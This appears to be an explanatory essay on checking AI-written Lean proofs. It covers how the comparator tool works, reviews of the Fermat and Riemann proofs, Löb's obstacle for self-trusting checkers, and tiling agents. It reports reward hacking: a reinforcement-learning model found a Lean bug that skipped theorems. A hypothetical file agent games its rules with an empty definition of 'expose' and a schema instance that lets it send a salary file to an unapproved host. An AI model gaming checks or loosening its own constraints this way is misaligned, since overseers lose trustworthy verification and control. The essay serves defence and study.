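Lean's developers distinguish honest authors, who may make mistakes but want a valid proof, from malicious ones, who try to mislead. They classify unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Their manual describes four increasingly strict checks.

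| Check | What it rules out | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| The file builds without errors or warnings | gaps in the theorem's own proof, and honest bugs in the programs that search for proofs | the meaning of the statement, the authors of imported libraries, and every axiom in use |
| Lean lists the axioms behind the theorem | unfinished proofs anywhere among the results it depends on, and extra assumptions | the meaning of the statement, and the authors of imported libraries |
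| The kernel replays the stored proofs | theorems that a program added without showing them to the kernel, and some bugs in Lean's record-keeping | the meaning of the statement, the format of the stored files, and that nobody has tampered with the computer |
| A tool compares the theorem with a statement that a trusted party wrote in advance, and several kernels check the proof | deliberate deception, and bugs that some but not all of the kernels share | the trusted statement, the comparison tool, its sandbox, and Lean's logic |

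The second check works because Lean records an unfinished proof as an axiom. A file that imports an unproved lemma can still build, but the axiom will appear in the list.

Rute's theorem passes the first three checks. They all take the statement in the file as given, so they cannot detect that it is the wrong statement.

Replay can also overlook a simpler problem, a theorem that is missing altogether. In 2025 a model from the AI company DeepSeek, trained by reinforcement learning to prove theorems, found a bug that made Lean skip a theorem without recording it. The replay tool does not check that the theorem exists, so it would have found nothing wrong. Breitner has seen no agent try to attack Lean unprompted, but Rute points out that a model needs no such plan, because in training it tries millions of things and repeats the ones that earn a reward.

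### How comparator works

The tool for the fourth check is called comparator, and it takes two files. The *challenge* contains the theorem's statement with a placeholder for the proof, and has to come from someone trustworthy. The *solution* comes from the untrusted party. It contains the same theorem with a proof, along with any definitions and lemmas the proof needs. Henrik Böving, who developed the tool, explained its design in reply to questions from Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*. The user should assume that the challenge is fine and that the solution is "arbitrarily evil". Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, lists much the same steps:

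1. The user names the theorems to check and the axioms to allow.
2. Comparator compiles the challenge and exports it as explicit expressions, without notation.
3. It compiles the solution inside a sandbox, because compiling a Lean file can run any program its author chose to put there. It exports the result in a separate process, so a corrupted file can at worst take over the exporter.
4. It collects every definition that the challenge's statement uses, then every definition that those use, and so on. The solution must contain identical copies of all of them.
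5. It rejects the solution if a proof uses an axiom that is not on the list.
6. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel, and through other kernels if the user wants.

Rute's theorem fails at step 4 because the symbol + stands for ordinary addition in the challenge but multiplication in the solution. Comparator checks statements symbol by symbol, so it would also reject a statement that meant the same thing but was built differently, which is the right way for it to err. In Böving's account from October 2025, everything after the export took 176 lines of code.

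None of this helps if the challenge is wrong. Böving warned against generating challenges automatically from an AI system's output. Rute agreed that the challenge has to be right but doubted how much the method would help, because many challenges will contain mistakes and many proofs will come without a challenge.

### Buzzard's four questions

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, with the company itself as the only named author, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Many came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain Mathlib, responded in November with Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog about how to interpret such code. He recommends asking four questions:

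1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

To show why the first check comes first, Buzzard wrote a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles false statements, and the error shows up only when someone tries to prove one.

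Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every paper's main theorem, but readers might easily have taken "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean". OpenAI has also retracted three papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error.

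Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining theorems to fail. People simply hadn't asked the four questions about all of them yet.

### The Fermat proof

Buzzard had already done most of this work for one large AI proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. Buzzard was leading a five-year project to do the same by hand. In Xena's *FLT* (2026) he explains that the agents followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument, not the modern proof he had been formalising.

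Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. The comparison tool confirmed that the final theorem was the one already stated in Mathlib, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

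Buzzard also checked for cheating by asking an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since tricks that change how Lean reads a file would probably be there. The agent returned about 100 lines, which set up shorthand for writing proofs. It could have missed something, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison, but it is an independent check for some of the same problems.

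In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare the proof's intermediate results with the papers behind them. Some of the formal results covered only the special curves that the argument needs, and others relied on different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error, and they don't affect Fermat's theorem itself, whose statement uses only natural numbers, addition, powers and inequality. But they matter to anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate results or cite them as formal versions of the published ones.

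### How the Riemann hypothesis proof got its certificate

Levent Alpöge released the Riemann hypothesis proof on November 20, 2026. It has 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct. The statement goes through Buzzard's four questions.

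The communities did not have to translate the hypothesis into Lean, because Mathlib already contained a version that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In words, it reads: if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The exclusion of 1 is a precaution. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value there, but every function in Lean has to return something.)

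Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran checks with Anthropic's Claude Code and recorded the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also found that the proof's copies of 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

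To answer the third question, members of the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that file with Alpöge's theorem. The tools were comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, the checker that Breitner and Claude had proved consistent. In both comparisons, Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the Mathlib statement.

Then came the proof itself. On the first evening Sutherland already had acceptances from three checkers besides Lean's own kernel:

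- nanoda, in 28 minutes
- con-leche, in a little over three minutes
- lean4lean, which needed a higher limit on computation steps for five of the modules

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it contained one inductive type that they didn't support. The newest version of con-leche supported it. By the next day, the communities could list Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers as having checked the proof. All of them worked from an inert export of the proof, so no program hidden in the source could interfere.

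Nobody had to read Alpöge's definitions for any of this. The file that states the hypothesis and four related theorems depends on 51,692 declarations from Lean and Mathlib, while the full proof contains 1,468,418 declarations. The new definitions among those appear in the proof but not in the statement. A kernel uses only the content of a definition, not what its name suggests. If Claude had misnamed some class of functions or defined it wrongly, every lemma about that class would have been about the wrong thing, but the class could still have contributed to the proof only through facts that really follow. Cleared was safe for the same reason, since adding a properly defined word doesn't make anything new provable about the old ones.

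### When the statement needs the AI's own words

Checking only the final statement is enough only if people have already vetted every definition it uses. Mathlib has many such definitions for number theory because volunteers have spent years adding them, but other subjects are not as well covered. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

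Buzzard's most striking case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced that its AI had proved it in Lean. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. They cover all the *sporadic* groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the system's success in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

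A completed proof is good evidence against accidental errors in the definitions. In the classification of finite simple groups, for example, if someone defines one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group will normally be missing from the list, so the theorem will be false and unprovable. But a proof is not evidence against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and almost trivial to prove. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs is under pressure to err in this direction, and the file agent's empty definition of "expose" is the same kind of error.

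Comparator can accept definitions from the solution, but it gives a weaker guarantee for them. The challenge leaves a *definition hole*, and comparator checks that the solution fills it with something of the right name and type, without forbidden axioms. The tool's documentation gives the example of a hole that must be filled with a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is True or False, but a solution can pass by giving the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. Lean's developers therefore require another verifier, possibly a human one, for every solution that fills a hole.

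For the file agent, a person would need to read the definition of "expose", then any new terms it uses, and so on down to words the company already trusts. Rute suggests avoiding some of this reading by having a trusted person restate the theorem independently and requiring the untrusted system to prove the new version from its own result. The company could restate its demand with Reaches, the predicate that holds when a file's contents become readable at a host by any route. The demand would then be that no action may make Reaches true of a secret file and an unapproved host. If the agent can derive this from its theorem, nobody needs to know what "expose" means. If "expose" applies to nothing, the agent's theorem won't help with the derivation.

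The method fails when the vetted vocabulary can't express what the company cares about. It also depends on a correct description of what each tool does.

### Translation from ordinary language

Companies mostly write their rules in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them before a checker can use them. The problem is hardest when an AI system does the translating. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks called *autoformalisation*. In the first, people already have a faithful Lean statement of a theorem, and the AI translates a written proof of it into Lean. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, without changing its meaning.

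Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for that proof in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance therefore confirmed the theorem but not the argument they had supplied.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Another estimate differs in both form and proof. The researchers object that the Lean code doesn't certify the written argument, though they accept that the code establishes the theorem and do not say that the paper is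 wrong.

This difference matters to the file agent's company if reviewers rely on explanations. Suppose the agent asks for a new tool and submits a Lean proof and a page of English arguing that the tool is safe. The proof may be valid even if the English argument doesn't work, and a reviewer who reads only the English may approve something broader than the theorem supports.

The second task can go wrong even when the wording is careful. In another example from Bastounis and colleagues, a textbook defines a number as the least n for which a certain equation has no solution, then states a trivial fact about a fraction built from that number. If the equation is x + y = n, in natural numbers, it always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so the number doesn't exist and the fraction is meaningless. But Lean's function for the least member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that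 uses this function loses the textbook's assumption that the number exists, so the fraction gets the value 1 and Lean proves the trivial fact about it.

A rule about files could fail in the same way. Suppose the company wants backups to go to the first host on the approved list, and the agent translates "first" with a function that returns a default host when the list is empty. If the default is a host called mirror, and the security team empties the list during an emergency, the translated rule will send backups to mirror.

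Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always detect a missing object of this kind. To show that the textbook's number exists, one has to find an n for which the equation has no solution. With an oracle that decides whether any given equation can be solved, one could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until such an n turned up, but if there were none, the search would never end. They show that for equations with enough unknowns, no other method can always settle the question either, even on a machine that could solve the halting problem. Other ambiguities in mathematical texts are harder still, and there is no limit to how hard they can be.

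This result is about the worst case, which a company's file rules are unlikely to approach. A cautious translator can also avoid the problem by refusing to name an object until someone has proved that it exists, though it would then reject some good definitions, as the fast tests for conservativity do.

A plain misreading is harder to guard against. If the original statement is that there are infinitely many odd numbers and the translator writes "prime" instead of "odd", the result is a true theorem with a valid proof, and every object in it exists. People can find the mistake only by comparing the translation with the original text.

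AI reviewers have not been reliable at checking whether Lean statements match the original text. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations, and had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, then examined one book in which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised. He could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Newer models may well do better, but in this case people who knew the subject found the errors by reading the Lean statements next to the book.

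## Can a system prove that its own extended checker is safe to adopt?

So far the language has grown while the checker stayed the same. But an agent that writes thousands of proofs will eventually benefit from a better checker, perhaps one that accepts in a single step what the old one accepts only in fifty. Suppose the company will switch to a new checker if the file agent can supply a proof, accepted by the old checker, that everything the new one accepts is true. Theorems by Gödel and Löb show that when the new checker is as strong as the old one, no such proof exists unless the old system is already inconsistent. But a different claim about the new checker can be provable, and it gives the company most of what it needs.

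### Gödel, Tarski and Löb

Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. One example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. We can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so sentences in T's language can describe T's own proofs. ⌜A⌝ is the code of the sentence A, and □A is the arithmetical sentence that means "T has a proof of A". T ⊢ A means that T in fact proves A.

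- *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (1931): T can't prove its own consistency. In symbols, T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1).
- *Tarski's theorem* (1933): no formula in T's own vocabulary defines truth for that vocabulary. That is, no formula True(x) satisfies T ⊢ True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A.
- *Löb's theorem* (1955): if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A. T can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can prove A anyway.

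All three depend on a method for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any formula φ(x), there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ φ(⌜S⌝). If T could define truth, we could choose S so that T proves S ↔ ¬True(⌜S⌝). T would also prove True(⌜S⌝) ↔ S, so T would be inconsistent.

Löb's proof uses three facts about □. If T proves A, it also proves □A. T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. T also proves □A → □□A. Suppose T proves □A → A, and choose a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → A).

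1. T can prove that a proof of L would yield a proof of □L → A. So T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □A).
2. T also proves □L → □□L, so T ⊢ □L → □A.
3. By the starting assumption, T ⊢ □L → A.
4. The right-hand side of L's definition is exactly this, so T ⊢ L.
5. Hence T ⊢ □L, and by step 3, T ⊢ A.

Gödel's theorem follows if we let A be 0 = 1. "0 = 1 has no proof" is equivalent to "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

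### Why the soundness proof can't exist

Here □′A means "the new checker accepts some proof of A". The company wants a proof of □′A → A for every sentence A. It needs a separate claim for each sentence because, by Tarski's theorem, T has no truth predicate with which to state them all at once. If T proves all these claims, and also proves that the new checker is at least as strong as the old one (□A → □′A), then T proves □A → A for every sentence A. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every sentence A, so T is inconsistent.

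If A is Approved(mirror), the argument turns a proof of "if the new checker accepts a proof that mirror is approved, then mirror is approved" into a proof that mirror is approved. This applies even if the new checker is an exact copy of the one a company already uses, so a company with this policy could never approve such a copy.

T can still prove a sufficiently weak checker sound, and a stronger theory can prove T's checker sound, as set theory does for con-leche. For any particular text p, T can also prove "if p is a proof of A in T, then A". If p is such a proof, T can prove A by the same steps, and if it isn't, T can verify that. But T can't prove the general claim, which would cover whatever proofs turn up later.

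Even if a system could prove its own soundness, the proof would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent theory can prove any statement, including that it is consistent. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) makes the same point about programs, noting that a theorem prover may be able to prove that it has no bugs only because it has one.

### How Milawa replaces its checker

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa replaces its own checker ten times as it starts up. *A self-verifying theorem prover*, Davis's dissertation, starts from a Level 1 checker that accepts only the most primitive steps of logic. It is simple enough for people to establish its soundness by ordinary review. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe the command that replaces it. Before the kernel switches to a new checker, the current checker must accept a proof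 of what they call the *fidelity claim*. Roughly, the claim is:

for every x that the new checker accepts, there is a p that the Level 1 checker accepts, with the same conclusion as x

The fidelity claim is a claim of conservativity. In symbols it is □′A → □A, whereas the soundness claim was □′A → A. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the fidelity claim is only that two programs agree about what has a proof, not that A is true. When the new checker is an exact copy of the old one, the claim is trivial, since x itself can serve as p. People who already trust Level 1 can conclude that the new checker is safe, but they draw that conclusion outside the system.

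One of Milawa's new rules shows what such a proof involves. Level 1 has no rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A", but it can get there in three lines:

1. A or B (given)
2. not-A or A (a basic schema of the logic)
3. B or A (from lines 1 and 2 by the cut rule)

The Level 2 checker accepts the change in one step. To justify this, Davis wrote a function that adds the two missing lines to any proof of "A or B". Davis then proved that Level 1 always accepts the result, so nobody has to run the function.

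Level 2 adds 26 rules like this one. The proof of its fidelity claim uses 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes because it can use only Level 1 steps. Later levels add more powerful methods, such as rewriting and splitting a problem into cases, and the checker at each level verifies the fidelity of the next. Davis and Myreen measured the effect by having Milawa try to prove the same theorem at every level. The Level 1 attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

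| Level | What the level adds | Size of the proof (million cells) | Time to check it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 5 | records of which terms are equal | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 8 | records of rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 11 | all remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

The fidelity claim is about the new checker as the logic defines it, but the machine runs a program of the same name. If the two differed, the proof might not apply to the program that runs. To keep them the same, Milawa's kernel creates the program and the logical definition together, and doesn't let users redefine the kernel's own functions.

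The other condition is that whenever the old theory proves that an old proof exists, one really does exist. Consistency doesn't guarantee this. Let U be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". U is consistent, because a contradiction in U would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But U proves that PA has a proof of 0 = 1, and therefore that U has a proof of everything. So U proves the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts any text, and a system based on U would adopt that checker even though the claim is false. Davis and Myreen address this from outside the system, using a different theorem prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic proves only true statements, that its kernel follows the logic, and that the machine code underneath runs the kernel correctly.

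Milawa's later checkers can prove only what Level 1 could in principle prove. The company wants this restriction, although it would seriously limit a mathematician looking for new axioms. If an extension also adds vocabulary, the agent can prove the fidelity claim only for sentences in the old vocabulary. It does this by supplying a program that translates the extended system's proofs of those sentences into proofs in the old system, along with a proof that the program always works.

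### Adding a truth predicate to arithmetic

Tarski's theorem says that PA can't define truth for its own sentences. We can still add a new predicate True that applies to sentences in the old vocabulary, and the result shows how a harmless-looking word can bring in new assumptions. PA has a few axioms about addition and multiplication, together with the *induction schema*, a template that yields one axiom for every formula φ:

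φ(0) ∧ ∀n (φ(n) → φ(n+1)) → ∀n φ(n)

The simplest way to introduce True is to add the axiom True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for each old sentence A. This extension is conservative over PA. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, for sentences A₁ to Aₖ, so we can turn it into a proof in PA by replacing True(x) with "x is ⌜A₁⌝ and A₁, or x is ⌜A₂⌝ and A₂", and so on up to Aₖ.

These axioms are too weak to prove general facts about truth. For that, logicians use axioms that apply to all sentences at once:

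- an equation is true exactly when its two sides have the same value
- ¬A is true exactly when A is not true
- "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true
- "for all x, A(x)" is true exactly when A(n) is true for every number n

If the induction schema still covers only formulas in the old vocabulary, this extension is conservative too. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan published a proof in 1981. (It is conservative only in the deductive sense. Lachlan showed that some models of PA leave no room for a predicate that obeys these axioms.)

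Now let the schema cover formulas that contain True. The system can then prove that PA is consistent:

1. Every axiom of PA is true. For the instances of PA's own induction schema, the proof uses induction on "A(n) is true".
2. The rules of inference lead from true sentences only to true sentences.
3. So, by induction on n, every sentence with a PA proof of at most n lines is true.
4. 0 = 1 is not true, so PA has no proof of it.

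The extension proves the consistency of PA, a sentence in the old vocabulary that PA can't prove, so it is no longer conservative. This happens even though nobody has added an axiom about numbers. The truth axioms alone were conservative, and the wording of the induction schema hasn't changed. But the schema applies to every formula, and the new vocabulary adds formulas, so induction now covers more cases.

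A constraint language can contain schemas too. Suppose the company wants labels to follow copies and adopts this template, with one instance for each predicate P that applies to files:

∀f ∀g: Copy(f, g) ∧ P(f) → P(g)

At first Secret is the only such predicate, so the template's only instance is that a copy of a secret file is secret. Menu is recorded as not secret, and memo as having started as a copy of menu, but somebody has since pasted salaries into memo. The agent now defines Harmless(f) as ¬Secret(f), and the template gains a new instance, that a copy of a harmless file is harmless. The agent can then derive that memo is harmless and therefore not secret, so it may send memo to mirror.

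This definition passes the earlier tests. It still created a permission, because the template covers only single words and not every formula built from them. If the template had covered every formula, ¬Secret would already have been one of its cases, and the definition would have added nothing. Words without a definition, like True, could still have added something. A reviewer should therefore treat every new instance of a schema as an assumption the agent has asked for, even if the agent never mentioned it.

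### Gödel machines

Researchers who study self-improving AI have run into the same obstacle. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite all of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which measures expected future reward.

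The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than continuing to search. When it finds such a pair, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite the searcher too. The proof already accounts for better programs the searcher might find later, because the utility of continuing to search includes that chance. From this, Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent.

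Consistency looks too weak for that conclusion. U is consistent but proves false statements, so a machine with axioms like U's could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem requires that whatever the machine proves is true, and the machine can't prove that about itself.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, but thinks this shouldn't worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". Humans can do more in the case of self-trust. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) points out that designers justify a proof-based agent by believing that its theory's theorems are true. The agent can't use that argument to justify a successor with the same design.

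The difficulty affects even modest improvements, such as making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, which Schmidhuber suggests may be easy to prove valuable. The machine may well be able to prove that the faster searcher finds the same rewrites sooner, since that claim, like Milawa's fidelity claims, compares two programs. But finding rewrites sooner is useful only if the rewrites are good. The machine has only the guarantee that each future rewrite will come with a proof, so to prove that those rewrites are good, it would need to infer that what is provable is true.

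### Tiling agents and the procrastination paradox

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like tiles in a repeating pattern. Each agent takes an action only after proving that it serves the agent's goal. Building a successor is an action, so the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will serve the goal.

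Fallenstein and Soares study a version that closely resembles the file agent and its checker. An untrusted *suggester* proposes an action a, with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent does a, and otherwise it does the fallback action. Now suppose that a is a rewrite that installs a new suggester and verifier. To approve it, the agent could argue as follows:

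1. From the new agent's code, it will either take the fallback action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. If an action is provably at least as good, it is at least as good.
3. So the new agent will do at least as well as the fallback.

Löb's theorem blocks step 2 when both agents use the same theory. Adding that step as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares show that the problem doesn't depend on fine points of logic. Their example is an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed at some time. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that waiting will meet the goal, so it waits. The next version reasons in the same way, and the button never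 gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses standard set theory can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a way around the obstacle, which is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the assumption that what Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory. A company might find it tolerable, since people could add a stronger theory by hand when the agent nears T₀.

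Fallenstein and Soares report a better result from earlier work. It is an endless sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next can be trusted, but only about claims of the form "at every time t, condition C holds", where a program can check C at each t. All the theories prove only truths, and an agent can use them to justify any number of rewrites. Löb's theorem allows this because no theory in the sequence can prove that the next one is as strong as itself.

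The restriction on form suits constraints well. "No secret file is ever on an unapproved host" has the right form if a program can inspect the company's machines at each moment, but "The button gets pressed eventually" does not. Fallenstein and Soares also fit goals measured by a sum of rewards into this form by giving later rewards less weight. Their result applies to agents that reason by formal proof from an exact description of their environment, an assumption Fallenstein and Soares admit is unrealistic.

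### Vingean reflection

An agent could avoid some of these problems by listing everything its successor will do and checking each item, but an agent that could predict a more capable successor in that much detail would already be as capable. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning applied to systems similar to oneself. In proof-based models, the agent proves general statements such as "every action the successor takes will be safe" without working out what those actions are.

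Fallenstein and Soares wrote a second paper on this, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the nonprofit behind most of this work.) The obstacle is hard to avoid because the successor's proofs don't exist yet, so the agent needs the general claim. If the agent could examine the proofs one at a time, it would need only the individual claims, which Löb's theorem allows.

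Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of the idea in the higher-order logic HOL. They used an outer copy of HOL, with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets, to show that an inner copy's theorems are true. The inner copy lacks this assumption, so it can't do the same for a third copy. To reduce this asymmetry, they added a technique called *model polymorphism*, which lets a designer step from "provable" to "true" several times when verifying a system that replaces itself.

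### Hierarchies of theories

The descending theories of the tiling agents are one use of an older idea. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when you start with a theory T₀, add the axiom that T₀ is consistent to get T₁, add the axiom that T₁ is consistent to get T₂, and continue past all the finite stages. He proved that every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this mechanical test" becomes provable soon after the first infinite stage. In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended this to every true sentence of arithmetic by adding a stronger principle than consistency at each step.

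To state that an infinite stage is consistent, one needs a program that lists its axioms, and different programs for the same stage can lead to different theorems. Turing's proof uses a program with the desired statement built into it. Knowing that this program describes the right stage requires already knowing that the statement is true, so the infinite stages don't offer a way to escape incompleteness.

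The finite stages are easier to understand, and a company could use them. But each step up adds an assumption that makes some old sentences provable for the first time, so it needs approval like any other non-conservative request. The agent can't supply the justification, because Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of the current theory's consistency within that theory.

### Probabilistic self-trust

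Another approach is to give up certainty. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities and be almost exactly right. Let P(A) be the probability the system gives to a sentence A. Whenever P(A) is strictly between two fractions a and b, the system gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(A) is between a and b".

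The word "almost" is needed to avoid the liar paradox. Take a sentence S that is equivalent to "P(S) is less than 1". If P(S) were 0.9, the system would be certain that P(S) is below 0.95, and therefore certain of S. That would make P(S) equal to 1, a contradiction. The same argument excludes every value below 1, so P(S) must be 1. Since the system is certain of S, it is also certain that P(S) is less than 1. This belief is false, but the error is smaller than any fraction the system can name.

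The existence proof doesn't provide a way to compute these probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares also report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof, so replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the danger of too much self-trust.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study this question for agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners, but note that he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. They sketch basic results showing that agents do preserve them under several versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing any evidence. This approach may describe learned systems better than proofs do, but it is less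 useful to a company that wants its checker to refuse every transfer without a valid proof.

### A fixed outer theory

The remaining option is to verify every replacement in a theory the agent can't change. HOL4 serves as that theory for Milawa's kernel, and set theory does for con-leche. *Metamath Zero* (2019) describes John Harrison's 2006 proof about the proof assistant HOL Light as the earliest known case of a theorem prover verifying its own implementation. Harrison proved the logic sound relative to a set-theoretic model, which for full HOL requires an assumption that HOL itself doesn't make. The proof also didn't cover OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in, which let programs modify strings after creating them. Harrison warned in the paper that this could be used to violate soundness.

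An outer theory can't certify itself either, so people have to accept it on other grounds, such as long use and review. That is much easier if the theory rarely changes. With a stable outer theory, the agent can also improve its checker any number of times without running out of weaker theories, provided each version comes with a proof in the outer theory.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) builds a small system on this pattern, a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can change how the level below works. The system accepts a change only with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, which here means that existing programs keep their behaviour. In Amin's example, the change makes a number act as a function that multiplies, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The system refuses a change that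 would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. As with Publish, the accepted change gives a use to an expression that had none, so a company that relied on such expressions failing would lose that protection.

The tower also allows changes to the tests. The policy for what may pass from one level to the next is stored one level up, and an agent can change it only by passing that higher level's test. Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, stays outside the tower.

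## Can the rules for changing rules be protected from change?

Each level of Amin's tower has something above it that governs changes to it, but a national constitution usually doesn't. Its amendment clause is the highest rule for changing rules, so the only lawful way to change that clause is to use it. Legal philosophers disagree about whether using a clause to change itself makes sense, and courts have had to rule on legislatures that tried it. The file agent's company has the same problem. It needs a rule about who may change the rules, and an agent that can change that rule can eventually change all the others.

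### Ross's puzzle

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that an amendment clause can't validly amend itself. Ross's fullest statement of the argument appeared in 1969, and Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, examines it at book length. Ross treats a lawful change as a deduction from the rules in force. Suppose the company's change rule requires the security officer's signature, and the officer signs away this power:

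1. A change to the rules is valid if and only if the security officer signs it.
2. The officer has signed this change: "A change to the rules is valid if and only if the agent signs it."
3. So a change to the rules is valid if and only if the agent signs it.

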